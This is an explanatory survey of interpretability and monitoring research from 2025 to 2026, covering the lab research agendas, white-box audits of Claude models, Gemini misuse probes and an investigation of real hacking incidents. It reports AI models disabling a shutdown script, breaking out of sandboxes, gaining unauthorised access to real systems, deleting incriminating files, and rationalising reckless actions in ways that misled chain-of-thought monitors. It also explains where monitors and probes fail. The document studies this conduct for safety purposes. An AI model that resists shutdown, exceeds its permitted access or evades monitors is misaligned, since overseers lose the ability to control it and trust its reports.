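In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a research programme based on his view. The team said it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering over the past year and encouraged other researchers to do the same. It now chose problems by *comparative advantage*, measured progress on *proxy tasks*, and tried the simplest method first.

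Comparative advantage means working on safety problems that interpretability researchers are better placed than others to solve, whether or not the solution counts as interpretability. The team listed skills such as manipulating activations, investigating a single behaviour in depth, and finding explanations nobody had thought of. If better training data would solve a problem, somebody else can probably solve it more easily.

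A proxy task is an objective test that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, researchers who want to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise that they are being tested can try to suppress the same behaviour in a current model. Google DeepMind suggests judging a proxy by whether success on it would convince the researcher of progress towards the goal.

The team had learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It thought it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. Researchers had reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how small it had to be or what a given improvement would let them do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said practical tasks had shown that SAEs were better at discovering unknown concepts than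 at detecting known ones.

An experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the preference for simple methods most clearly. Researchers gave the model maths problems to solve in a computer terminal and warned it that the computer would shut down once Gemini asked for the next problem. Gemini sometimes found and disabled the shutdown script, which looked like resisting shutdown to protect itself. The researchers first read its chain of thought, which suggested that Gemini was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

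Google DeepMind also reports that in follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation for Gemini may not apply to other models. The case also depended on Gemini writing down what confused it. The team used to believe that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous than black-box methods, but concluded that both can mislead and that rigour comes from trying to disprove an explanation with several kinds of evidence.

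Several obstacles made the team doubt that anyone would soon reverse-engineer a large model. SAEs still left a substantial error that showed no sign of disappearing. Features may be spread across layers as well as neurons. In some networks, when researchers turn off one component, later components compensate, so the experiment underestimates what the first one did. Modern models also write long chains of thought and use tools, and each token they sample at random affects the computation that follows, so explaining how a model produced a single token covers very little of the process.

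The team suspected that models contain a fairly readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Interpretability had succeeded with the readable structure but made little progress on the rest. A partial account can therefore be useful even if it isn't a step towards a complete one.

### What pragmatism gives up

The change also altered what researchers expected interpretability to prove. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind described its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Researchers would investigate one suspicious act and decide whether the model had schemed or been confused. In the file-access example, they would ask whether the model knew that the check was defective. The answer would help the lab decide whether to fix one program or warn about the model itself, but it would provide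 no evidence about the model's other programs.

This makes the task much easier, as long as somebody notices the suspicious act. Anthropic's 2023 case for interpretability concerned a model that passes every test and gives nobody a reason to investigate. DeepMind's programme includes some work on this problem, such as low-compute probes that monitor for misbehaviour and searches for strange behaviour in training transcripts. But DeepMind no longer promises a way to tell whether such a model is aligned, which Anthropic had hoped for.

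A commenter on the post objected that researchers who always ask how their work will have an impact will miss the most important discoveries, and that Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would make possible. Google DeepMind had already partly conceded this. It accepted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, thought that some of the field should keep doing it, and admitted to disagreements within the team. But it believed that too many researchers already preferred such work because they found it satisfying. Its claim was about where one more researcher would be most useful, so showing that curiosity sometimes leads to important discoveries is not enough to refute it.

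The programme allows about two weeks of curiosity-driven exploration in a promising setting, after which the team looks for an objective test of what it has found. Google DeepMind contrasted this with the approach of Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic, which follows interesting questions wherever they lead, often for longer, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. DeepMind thought this approach suited Lindsey's team because the team had good judgement and was among the first to examine the internals of each new Claude model. Researchers without that access are less likely to come across something important by chance.

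*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that interpretability takes more resources than black-box methods, so always comparing the two will favour projects that score well, whether or not they increase understanding. DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers can use their explanation of a behaviour to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop it. This answers the objection only for explanations that already make useful predictions, because a theory that needs years of work before it predicts anything would still fail the two-week check.

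### OpenAI's case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's study of GPT-4's features, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published on 5 December, four days after DeepMind's post. He compared full understanding to using a debugger on a program. Without a debugger, a programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is happening. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals that several of those guesses were wrong. Researchers who test a model only from outside, or with a few probes, are like the programmer printing values, and they may never think to test the assumption that matters.

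Gao also argued that future models may differ greatly from current ones, and that researchers who don't know why an alignment method works can't predict when it will stop working. A steering vector that suppresses test recognition in one model could fail in the next for reasons nobody understands. DeepMind's reply is to keep testing methods on the newest models. This gives good evidence about small changes between models but less about a sudden change.

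In November 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had also published *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, an attempt to make full understanding easier. They trained networks to be easier to read from the start, whereas SAEs separate a model's features after training. They did this by limiting the number of connections in the network. Anthropic had earlier tried limiting how many neurons could be active at once, without success.

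In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of other components. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with only a few connections has a much simpler role, and a researcher can follow each connection by hand.

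They trained these models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task while every other component stayed fixed at its average activation. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

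This is a stricter test than an attribution graph provides, because the circuit has to do the task without error terms. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a given level of sparsity, larger models offered a better balance between ability and readable circuits. But the group had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and large commercial models have many thousands of times that number.

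Google DeepMind saw no signs that inherently readable models would become efficient enough for the largest systems. OpenAI's researchers tried a possible way round this problem, training a small sparse model together with connections that translate between its activations and those of an existing model. Their results were preliminary. If the method worked, developers could use the readable model to study particular behaviours in the model they deploy, without replacing it.

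The two sides also disagreed about how to measure progress. Gao considered it progress towards understanding when circuits became smaller and passed stricter tests. DeepMind wanted ambitious research to be judged on practical tasks, like any other method. The quotation-mark circuit falls short of DeepMind's standard because the explanation, though convincing, wasn't something any safety team needed. But almost any early result in a programme that eventually succeeded would have fallen short too, so the standard is more useful for choosing between methods that are ready to use than for deciding whether to start a long project.

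### Goodfire and the neurons that had one meaning

OpenAI built sparse models to make networks readable, but in October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued that ordinary networks are mostly readable already. Cammarata, then at Goodfire, had co-written *Zoom In* and worked on explaining GPT-2's neurons at OpenAI. His post, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, rejected superposition, the explanation he had helped create for mixed neurons.

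The main evidence was a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the claim and the reactions to it, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, often with smaller related ones, another 7% or so had two related functions, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. A pole is presumably one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative in such models, and the neuron may respond to something different in each case. Cammarata reported similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and left the details to a companion paper.

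To arrive at such labels, Cammarata looked for a single description of everything that activated a neuron, preferably not a list of nouns. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he re-examined the cat-and-car neuron from *Zoom In* and concluded that it detects V shapes. In a large language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to encoded web addresses. The decoded addresses and a translation of the Bengali both contained words with "pr".

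He attributed most apparent mixing to what he called *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and later extends to related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might call them unrelated, although each step made sense. On the superposition theory, by contrast, the concepts that share a neuron are unrelated. If neurons instead group related concepts, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need SAEs or specially trained networks.

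The enthusiasm was greatest among people who don't work on interpretability. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that it might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Mowshowitz quotes another post, in which a reader noticed that OpenAI staff from other fields were celebrating while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought the work was "fine". Mowshowitz considered the work a solid contribution that Cammarata had partly overstated. He warned that interpretability had not risen from 1.7% to 90% on any like-for-like comparison.

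The specialists had good reasons for their reserve. The percentage depends on judgements about what counts as one job and which offshoots are related. A determined person can find a common property in almost any list, so a description is convincing only if it also predicts new cases. Huang and colleagues applied this test in 2023 to OpenAI's best-scoring explanations of GPT-2's neurons, which often failed it. Better models and tools may have fixed the problem, but an audit has to repeat such tests to show that they have.

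Researchers had also found that some SAE features were less specific than their labels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature for God that might also respond to any vaguely religious text. Neurons that appear to have one meaning could have the same problem.

Even if the estimate is right, a good description of every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Qwen3-32B also has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, or 3.3 million poles, so 2–4% would leave about 65,000 to 130,000 poles unexplained. An auditor looking for a rare trigger can't rule out that it is among them.

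Cammarata replied that understanding builds on itself, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. He thought it might be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for something vague like "deception", which probably consists of several smaller mechanisms that people would recognise only after mapping the rest. This is the opposite of DeepMind's advice to begin with a particular problem. Cammarata called it highly speculative that studying neurons directly might be most of what the field needs. He works for a company that sells interpretability, so a replication by a group without that commercial interest would be especially useful.

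### Anthropic changes its priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had worked longest towards full understanding, had also changed direction. It now favoured research that it expected to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wanted to monitor misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

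Lindsey attributed the change to new needs. Claude and other models had carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time and which details of the situation had influenced them. Anthropic also had to explain the causes to the public. A year earlier, DeepMind had recommended pursuing this kind of question about particular acts.

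Monitoring had become more urgent because newer models could do more without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These are the labs' own measurements, but labs have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their monitoring. If less of a model's thinking appears in its text, overseers need to look at its activations to catch the same problems.

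Lindsey's list of the team's current directions includes safety applications but also keeps part of the older agenda, namely basic research on how models think and how training generalises. This research describes models at several levels of abstraction and no longer depends on breaking them down completely. Amodei's goal for 2027 did not specify a method, so Anthropic could still try to meet it with monitors and investigations instead of a complete scan.

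The labs now agree more about how to apply interpretability than about the theory behind it. DeepMind recommends probes that need little compute as a first line of defence, Anthropic wants to improve and deploy white-box monitoring, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. None of these uses requires a complete account of the model. DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved their interpretability teams towards near-term safety problems. Gao's essay argues for long-term work, but it is one researcher's view and doesn't show how OpenAI divides its resources.

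DeepMind and Anthropic also gave different reasons for moving away from full reverse-engineering. DeepMind was disappointed with progress towards full understanding and thought that better models had created more useful things to study. Anthropic emphasised urgent safety work, which could justify the change even if full understanding remained achievable. An efficient, well-tested way to reverse-engineer large models would answer DeepMind's main objection, but Anthropic's researchers would still have to investigate incidents. If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers who follow DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest method will turn to the activations sooner, because reading the chain of thought will explain fewer cases like Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown.

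## September 2025 to late 2026: interpretability in releases, monitoring and investigations

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already using interpretability on commercial models while researchers argued about how much of a model they could ever understand. Anthropic examined the internals of new Claude models before releasing them. DeepMind trained probes to detect people trying to misuse Gemini. Both companies also investigated cases in which a model had done something alarming.

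### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports the model's results on 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in more than 80% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely do anything harmful after writing this, so unconvincing scenarios may partly explain the perfect score.

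A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, so the researchers could not rely on dropping every response that mentioned a test and counting misbehaviour in the rest. They looked for unwritten suspicions in the model's activations, in what Anthropic believed was the first white-box audit of a leading model before release.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model from partway through post-training, and confirmed that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They then compared an early snapshot with the finished model and ranked the features by how much their average activity had grown. On the misalignment tests, several features near the top related to fakery, including "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". Another, "rationalism and AI safety", responded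 to discussions of AI safety and to the online communities where they take place. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only while the model processed the prompt, so these features could not have been responding to the model's own statements about a test.

A further comparison did not use features at all. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. *Logit diff amplification* exaggerates whatever has changed between two models by adding a multiple of the difference between their logits:

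$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

If the word "test" scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, then with $\alpha = 1$ it scores 4, and the amplified model is more likely to write it. When the change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was amplified, remarks about testing became more frequent and often came earlier in the response. In one scenario, the amplified version mentioned a test but Sonnet 4.5 did not, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 already had the information.

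### Suppressing the recognition

None of this showed that recognising a test changed what the model did, so the researchers steered the model away from that recognition using 14 directions in its activations. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and four were differences between the model's activations on paired texts. For one of these four, the researchers subtracted the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". Pushing the activations in the opposite direction at every token should make the model treat its situation as more real. The researchers set the strength by trial and error, because weak steering did nothing and strong steering made the model incoherent.

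| Test | Responses that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with the most effective direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made remarks about testing less frequent. Suppressing most of them left misaligned actions at zero or raised them to between 1% and 5%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features at the same strength reduced the remarks by less and produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

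Sonnet 4.5 therefore probably behaved well partly because it recognised tests. This does not seem to be the only reason, because even the steered model misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, whose rate on the research sabotage test was over 40%. When the researchers repeated the experiment on an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, misaligned actions rose more sharply, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Later training had apparently also improved the model in ways that did not depend on its noticing a test.

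The 8–9% comes from the most effective of 14 directions, applied to a model in an artificial state, so it does not estimate how often the released model would misbehave in real use. The 0% is also imprecise, because a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would show no failures on 100 independent prompts about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used to train Sonnet 4.5.

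A direction might also combine recognition of tests with something else, such as attention to ethics. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, since the pairs of texts mention neither good nor bad conduct. Steering may also have made the model reason less well. In one example, the steered model worked through some routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually write out some reasoning first. But the unsteered model had refused to delete the files and had not mentioned a test. Steering reversed that decision, so unstated recognition of the test may have contributed to the refusal.

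Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* concluded that the model appeared to have learned how to avoid behaviour that safety researchers dislike. But Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspected that noticing a test only made it focus more on its ethical principles. When steered, the model mostly followed harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying tests when asked to, compared with earlier models. Training may have made the model more likely to say that it might be in a test without making it better at telling tests from real use.

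Even on the milder interpretation, tests like these make a model look safer than it will be when it detects no sign of a test. Anthropic suggested repeating the experiment on future models to check the tests. This would show how much a good result depends on the model recognising that it is being tested.

### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment in a later system card, where it also used features to investigate responses that left out information a model had found worrying. By April 2026, when Anthropic published the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, this kind of work was a regular part of its release audits. hugobowne's *Overview*, an outside summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit. White-box analysis also linked internal representations of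 positive emotions to more impulsive actions, and those of negative emotions to more caution. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic again looked for unspoken recognition of tests and checked whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

Results for later models were mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one underlying model with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Interpretability analysis indicated that the model was aware of crossing a line while it did so. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported more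 uncertainty about its risk assessment because of incidents that had come to light over the summer.

Models' recognition of tests was still a problem in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 wrote that they might be in a test more frequently than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, so it also drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research.

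The 5.2 models did well on a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model, that had been deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Better training or more frequent recognition of tests could explain the fall, and the behavioural result alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also lists a section of the card on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, which programmers use to share code. He tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remained low.

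### Probes that read requests to Gemini

A release audit covers a few thousand conversations, and an auditor can spend hours on one of them, whereas a monitor has to check every request as it arrives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Arthur Conmy, one of the two lead authors, had already helped to put protections based on model internals into production.

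DeepMind trained its probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and set a score threshold above which the system treats a request as an attack. Having a second language model read each request instead can double the compute required if that model is as capable as the first. A probe needs far less because Gemini already computes the activations while processing the prompt.

A prompt has one set of activations for each token, and the probe has to turn them all into a single score. The simplest design gives each token a score and takes the average:

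$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. In DeepMind's earlier comparison with sparse autoencoders, a linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and one harmful sentence at the end of a large code base hardly changes the average. On long prompts, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks.

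An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens matter. With a single attention head, its score is

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{y}_j)}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}$$

where $\mathbf{y}_j$ is the activation after a small neural network has processed it. The learned vector $\mathbf{q}$ sets how much weight a token gets, and $\mathbf{v}$ sets its score. Suppose 50 tokens contain a harmful request and each has 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, they make up 89% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens they make up 0.8%, because the ordinary tokens outweigh them by sheer number. The attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts.

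Kramár and colleagues then replaced the weighted average with a maximum. In this design, called MultiMax, each head takes the score of its highest-scoring token, so harmless text cannot dilute the signal. But a single misleading token can now cause a false alarm, and a long prompt has many more tokens that might do so. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged almost 8% of harmless long prompts. DeepMind selected a compromise for further experiments. This design slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes the attention-weighted average inside each window, and uses the highest result. A brief request can still produce a high score, but a single misleading token has less effect.

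| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Sliding-window probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
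| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitor | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 33.87% | 2.21% |

DeepMind trained all the probes in this table only on short prompts. When it trained an attention probe on both short and long prompts, the overall error fell to 2.38%, but training took 22 times the resources. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically searches for better programs, found a design that worked on long prompts after training only on short ones.

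Kramár and colleagues say in one summary that they achieved better performance than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The cost advantage is clear, but in their own measurements the selected probe had a slightly higher error than Flash or Pro. Elsewhere they call the performance "comparable", which fits the results better, especially given the wide margins of error. On jailbreaks that were already public, the probe missed 2.4% of attacks and Flash missed 8.7%. The probe did much worse when Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised the attack as part of a story.

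### A million conversations

A small error rate still produces many false alarms when nearly all users are harmless. At the selected probe's rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts, a million harmless conversations would set off

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.007 = 7{,}000$$

false alarms. If they were all long prompts, the number would be 12,300. Flash would raise 3,000 on the short ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of the million conversations are short, undisguised attacks. The probe misses 8.6% of these and catches about 91, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real. A company that blocked every flagged request would mostly be blocking programmers at work. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times the weight of a missed attack when they set the threshold.

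The best monitor tested combines a probe with a language model, Flash. The probe clears requests with a low score, flags those with a very high one, and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. When Flash read about 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone. A combination could also beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The error margins of these options overlap, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy.

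DeepMind says this work informed the misuse probes it now runs in public versions of Gemini. That makes it one of the clearest cases of white-box research reaching a product, although DeepMind made the measurements itself. The study covers only cyberattacks, and only what users type, not what Gemini answers. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop an attacker who keeps adapting. Such a probe is a first filter that uses little compute, and it does not show why it flagged a request.

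### Newer ways to read activations

Probes are of little use to investigators who don't yet know what to look for. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that let investigators read activations in a more open-ended way.

Natural language autoencoders, a method from May 2026, revealed cases in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 where the model recognised a test without saying so. One model, the *verbaliser*, describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The accuracy of the rebuilt activation provides a built-in check on the description. In Anthropic's tests, the descriptions became more informative during training.

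But a false detail can survive this training if it regularly accompanies a certain kind of activation, because it then helps rebuild the activation as much as a true one. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it may fill gaps with details that are plausible in the situation. Investigators can generate several descriptions of one activation and keep only the claims that recur, which removes random inventions but not mistakes the verbaliser makes every time.

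The *Jacobian lens*, from a July 2026 paper on a "global workspace" in language models, produces words instead of paragraphs. (The phrase comes from a theory of consciousness, in which information becomes available to many mental processes at once.) A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. It records how much each number in an output would change if each number in an input changed slightly. To build the lens for layer $\ell$, researchers compute this table at a large number of positions in text and average the results:

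$$\bar{\mathbf{J}}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}_i}{\partial \mathbf{x}_{\ell,i}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{\ell,i}$ is the activation at position $i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ is what the later layers compute from it. Multiplying a new activation by $\bar{\mathbf{J}}_\ell$ estimates which words that activation would make the model more likely to produce. The Jacobian lens accounts for what later layers usually do, whereas the older logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one.

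Averaging also makes the lens vulnerable to noise. For example, if a small push in some direction raises the score for "Texas" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at three positions, but a noisy calculation gives $-7.5$ at a fourth, the average is $-1.5$ and the lens wrongly indicates that the direction counts against "Texas". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions distort the average in practice. Their October extension, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readings. In the example, dropping the fourth position would bring the average back to 0.5. The extension also changes how the sensitivities are calculated and filters out words that turn up spuriously.

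Researchers can check such a lens by giving a model problems that need an unstated intermediate step and seeing whether the lens finds it. In the Dallas example from circuit tracing, the lens should show "Texas" before the model writes "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens revealed such steps more reliably than the original. They asked readers to treat the result like remarks at a lab meeting, but they released the code and the lenses so other groups can test them. Even a good lens applies an average over many texts to a single prompt, and, as with a probe, what it finds may not affect the model's answer.

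### What Claude believed during real attacks

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated.

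Anthropic later withdrew that reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. It now saw two kinds of misalignment in the incidents: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they had pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing.

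Most of the evidence came from simple experiments on the case that worried Anthropic most, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of these results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real after about 1% of its actions.

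The researchers also rewound the transcript, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue. When they added stronger signs of a real network shortly before the model committed to its plan, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when the edited transcript stated unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet.

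DeepMind found the opposite when it investigated Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown. Clearer instructions always stopped Gemini's behaviour, which pointed to confusion. Mythos 5 changed its account of the situation when the evidence changed, but mostly kept acting as before. Its written belief that it was in a simulation therefore seems less likely to be the reason for its actions, and Anthropic had grounds to ask whether the model represented something different internally.

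It applied natural language autoencoders to 234 actions at which Mythos 5 had explicitly referred to a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoders' descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A simpler tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. The lens registered words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Both results are consistent with Mythos 5 having unwritten doubts about whether the environment was simulated.

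Neither is strong evidence. Interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often the descriptions would call a simulated environment real. "Real" is also ambiguous, since a description of a web page as real may mean only that the page loaded and works. In another test, 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers to later questions came with descriptions of rationalisation that recurred in at least three of five attempts. But the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so the autoencoder may just have described the text. Anthropic called the white-box results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive.

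A second case included a better comparison. When researchers asked an unreleased research model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it usually said no, then carried on anyway. The descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference is what one would expect if the tool were detecting something genuine, but a signal that appears in 5% of answers could easily be missing from a small comparison group by chance.

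Anthropic said it put the most trust in the model's chain of thought and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is a cautious position on new tools, but it is odd in this case because the chain of thought had misled the July investigation. The edited transcripts seem to provide the best evidence, since they let researchers compare what the model did under different conditions without trusting its explanations. Readings of the model's activations supported a suspicion that Anthropic already had good reasons to hold.

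They had not prevented the incidents either. Interpretability results in the June system card had already indicated that Mythos 5 was aware of crossing a line when it acted recklessly, but Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a real and a simulated network and could not be solved within its limits, so it had no activations from such a situation to examine. In a later reconstruction, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The latter two acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so their lower rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give the evaluation organisation METR wide access for an independent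 investigation.

The case also exposed a weakness in monitors that rely on written reasoning, which was already becoming less informative in newer models. Anthropic ran its new chain-of-thought monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

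## 2025 and 2026: oversight methods, readable reasoning and automated alignment research

The monitors that accepted Mythos 5's argument were oversight tools, models that read another model's reasoning and alert people to trouble. By 2026 all three labs had built such monitors, which drew little on debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling, the main oversight proposals of 2018. Google DeepMind was still working on debate and had published a new debate protocol, a training method and a study of human raters. But Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team had not yet published its experiments, which took up most of its effort.

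### Debates about a flaw nobody can find

Bob won the 2018 prime-counting debate because he could tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) studies debates in which a debater in Bob's position can't locate the error.

Suppose a number $x$ is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal a factor. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{x}$ into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. To find which of these ten claims is false, Bob would have to factor $x$, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody knowing an efficient way to do that. Alice then divides whichever range Bob challenges in the same way, so he will probably lose the debate even though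 he knows she is wrong.

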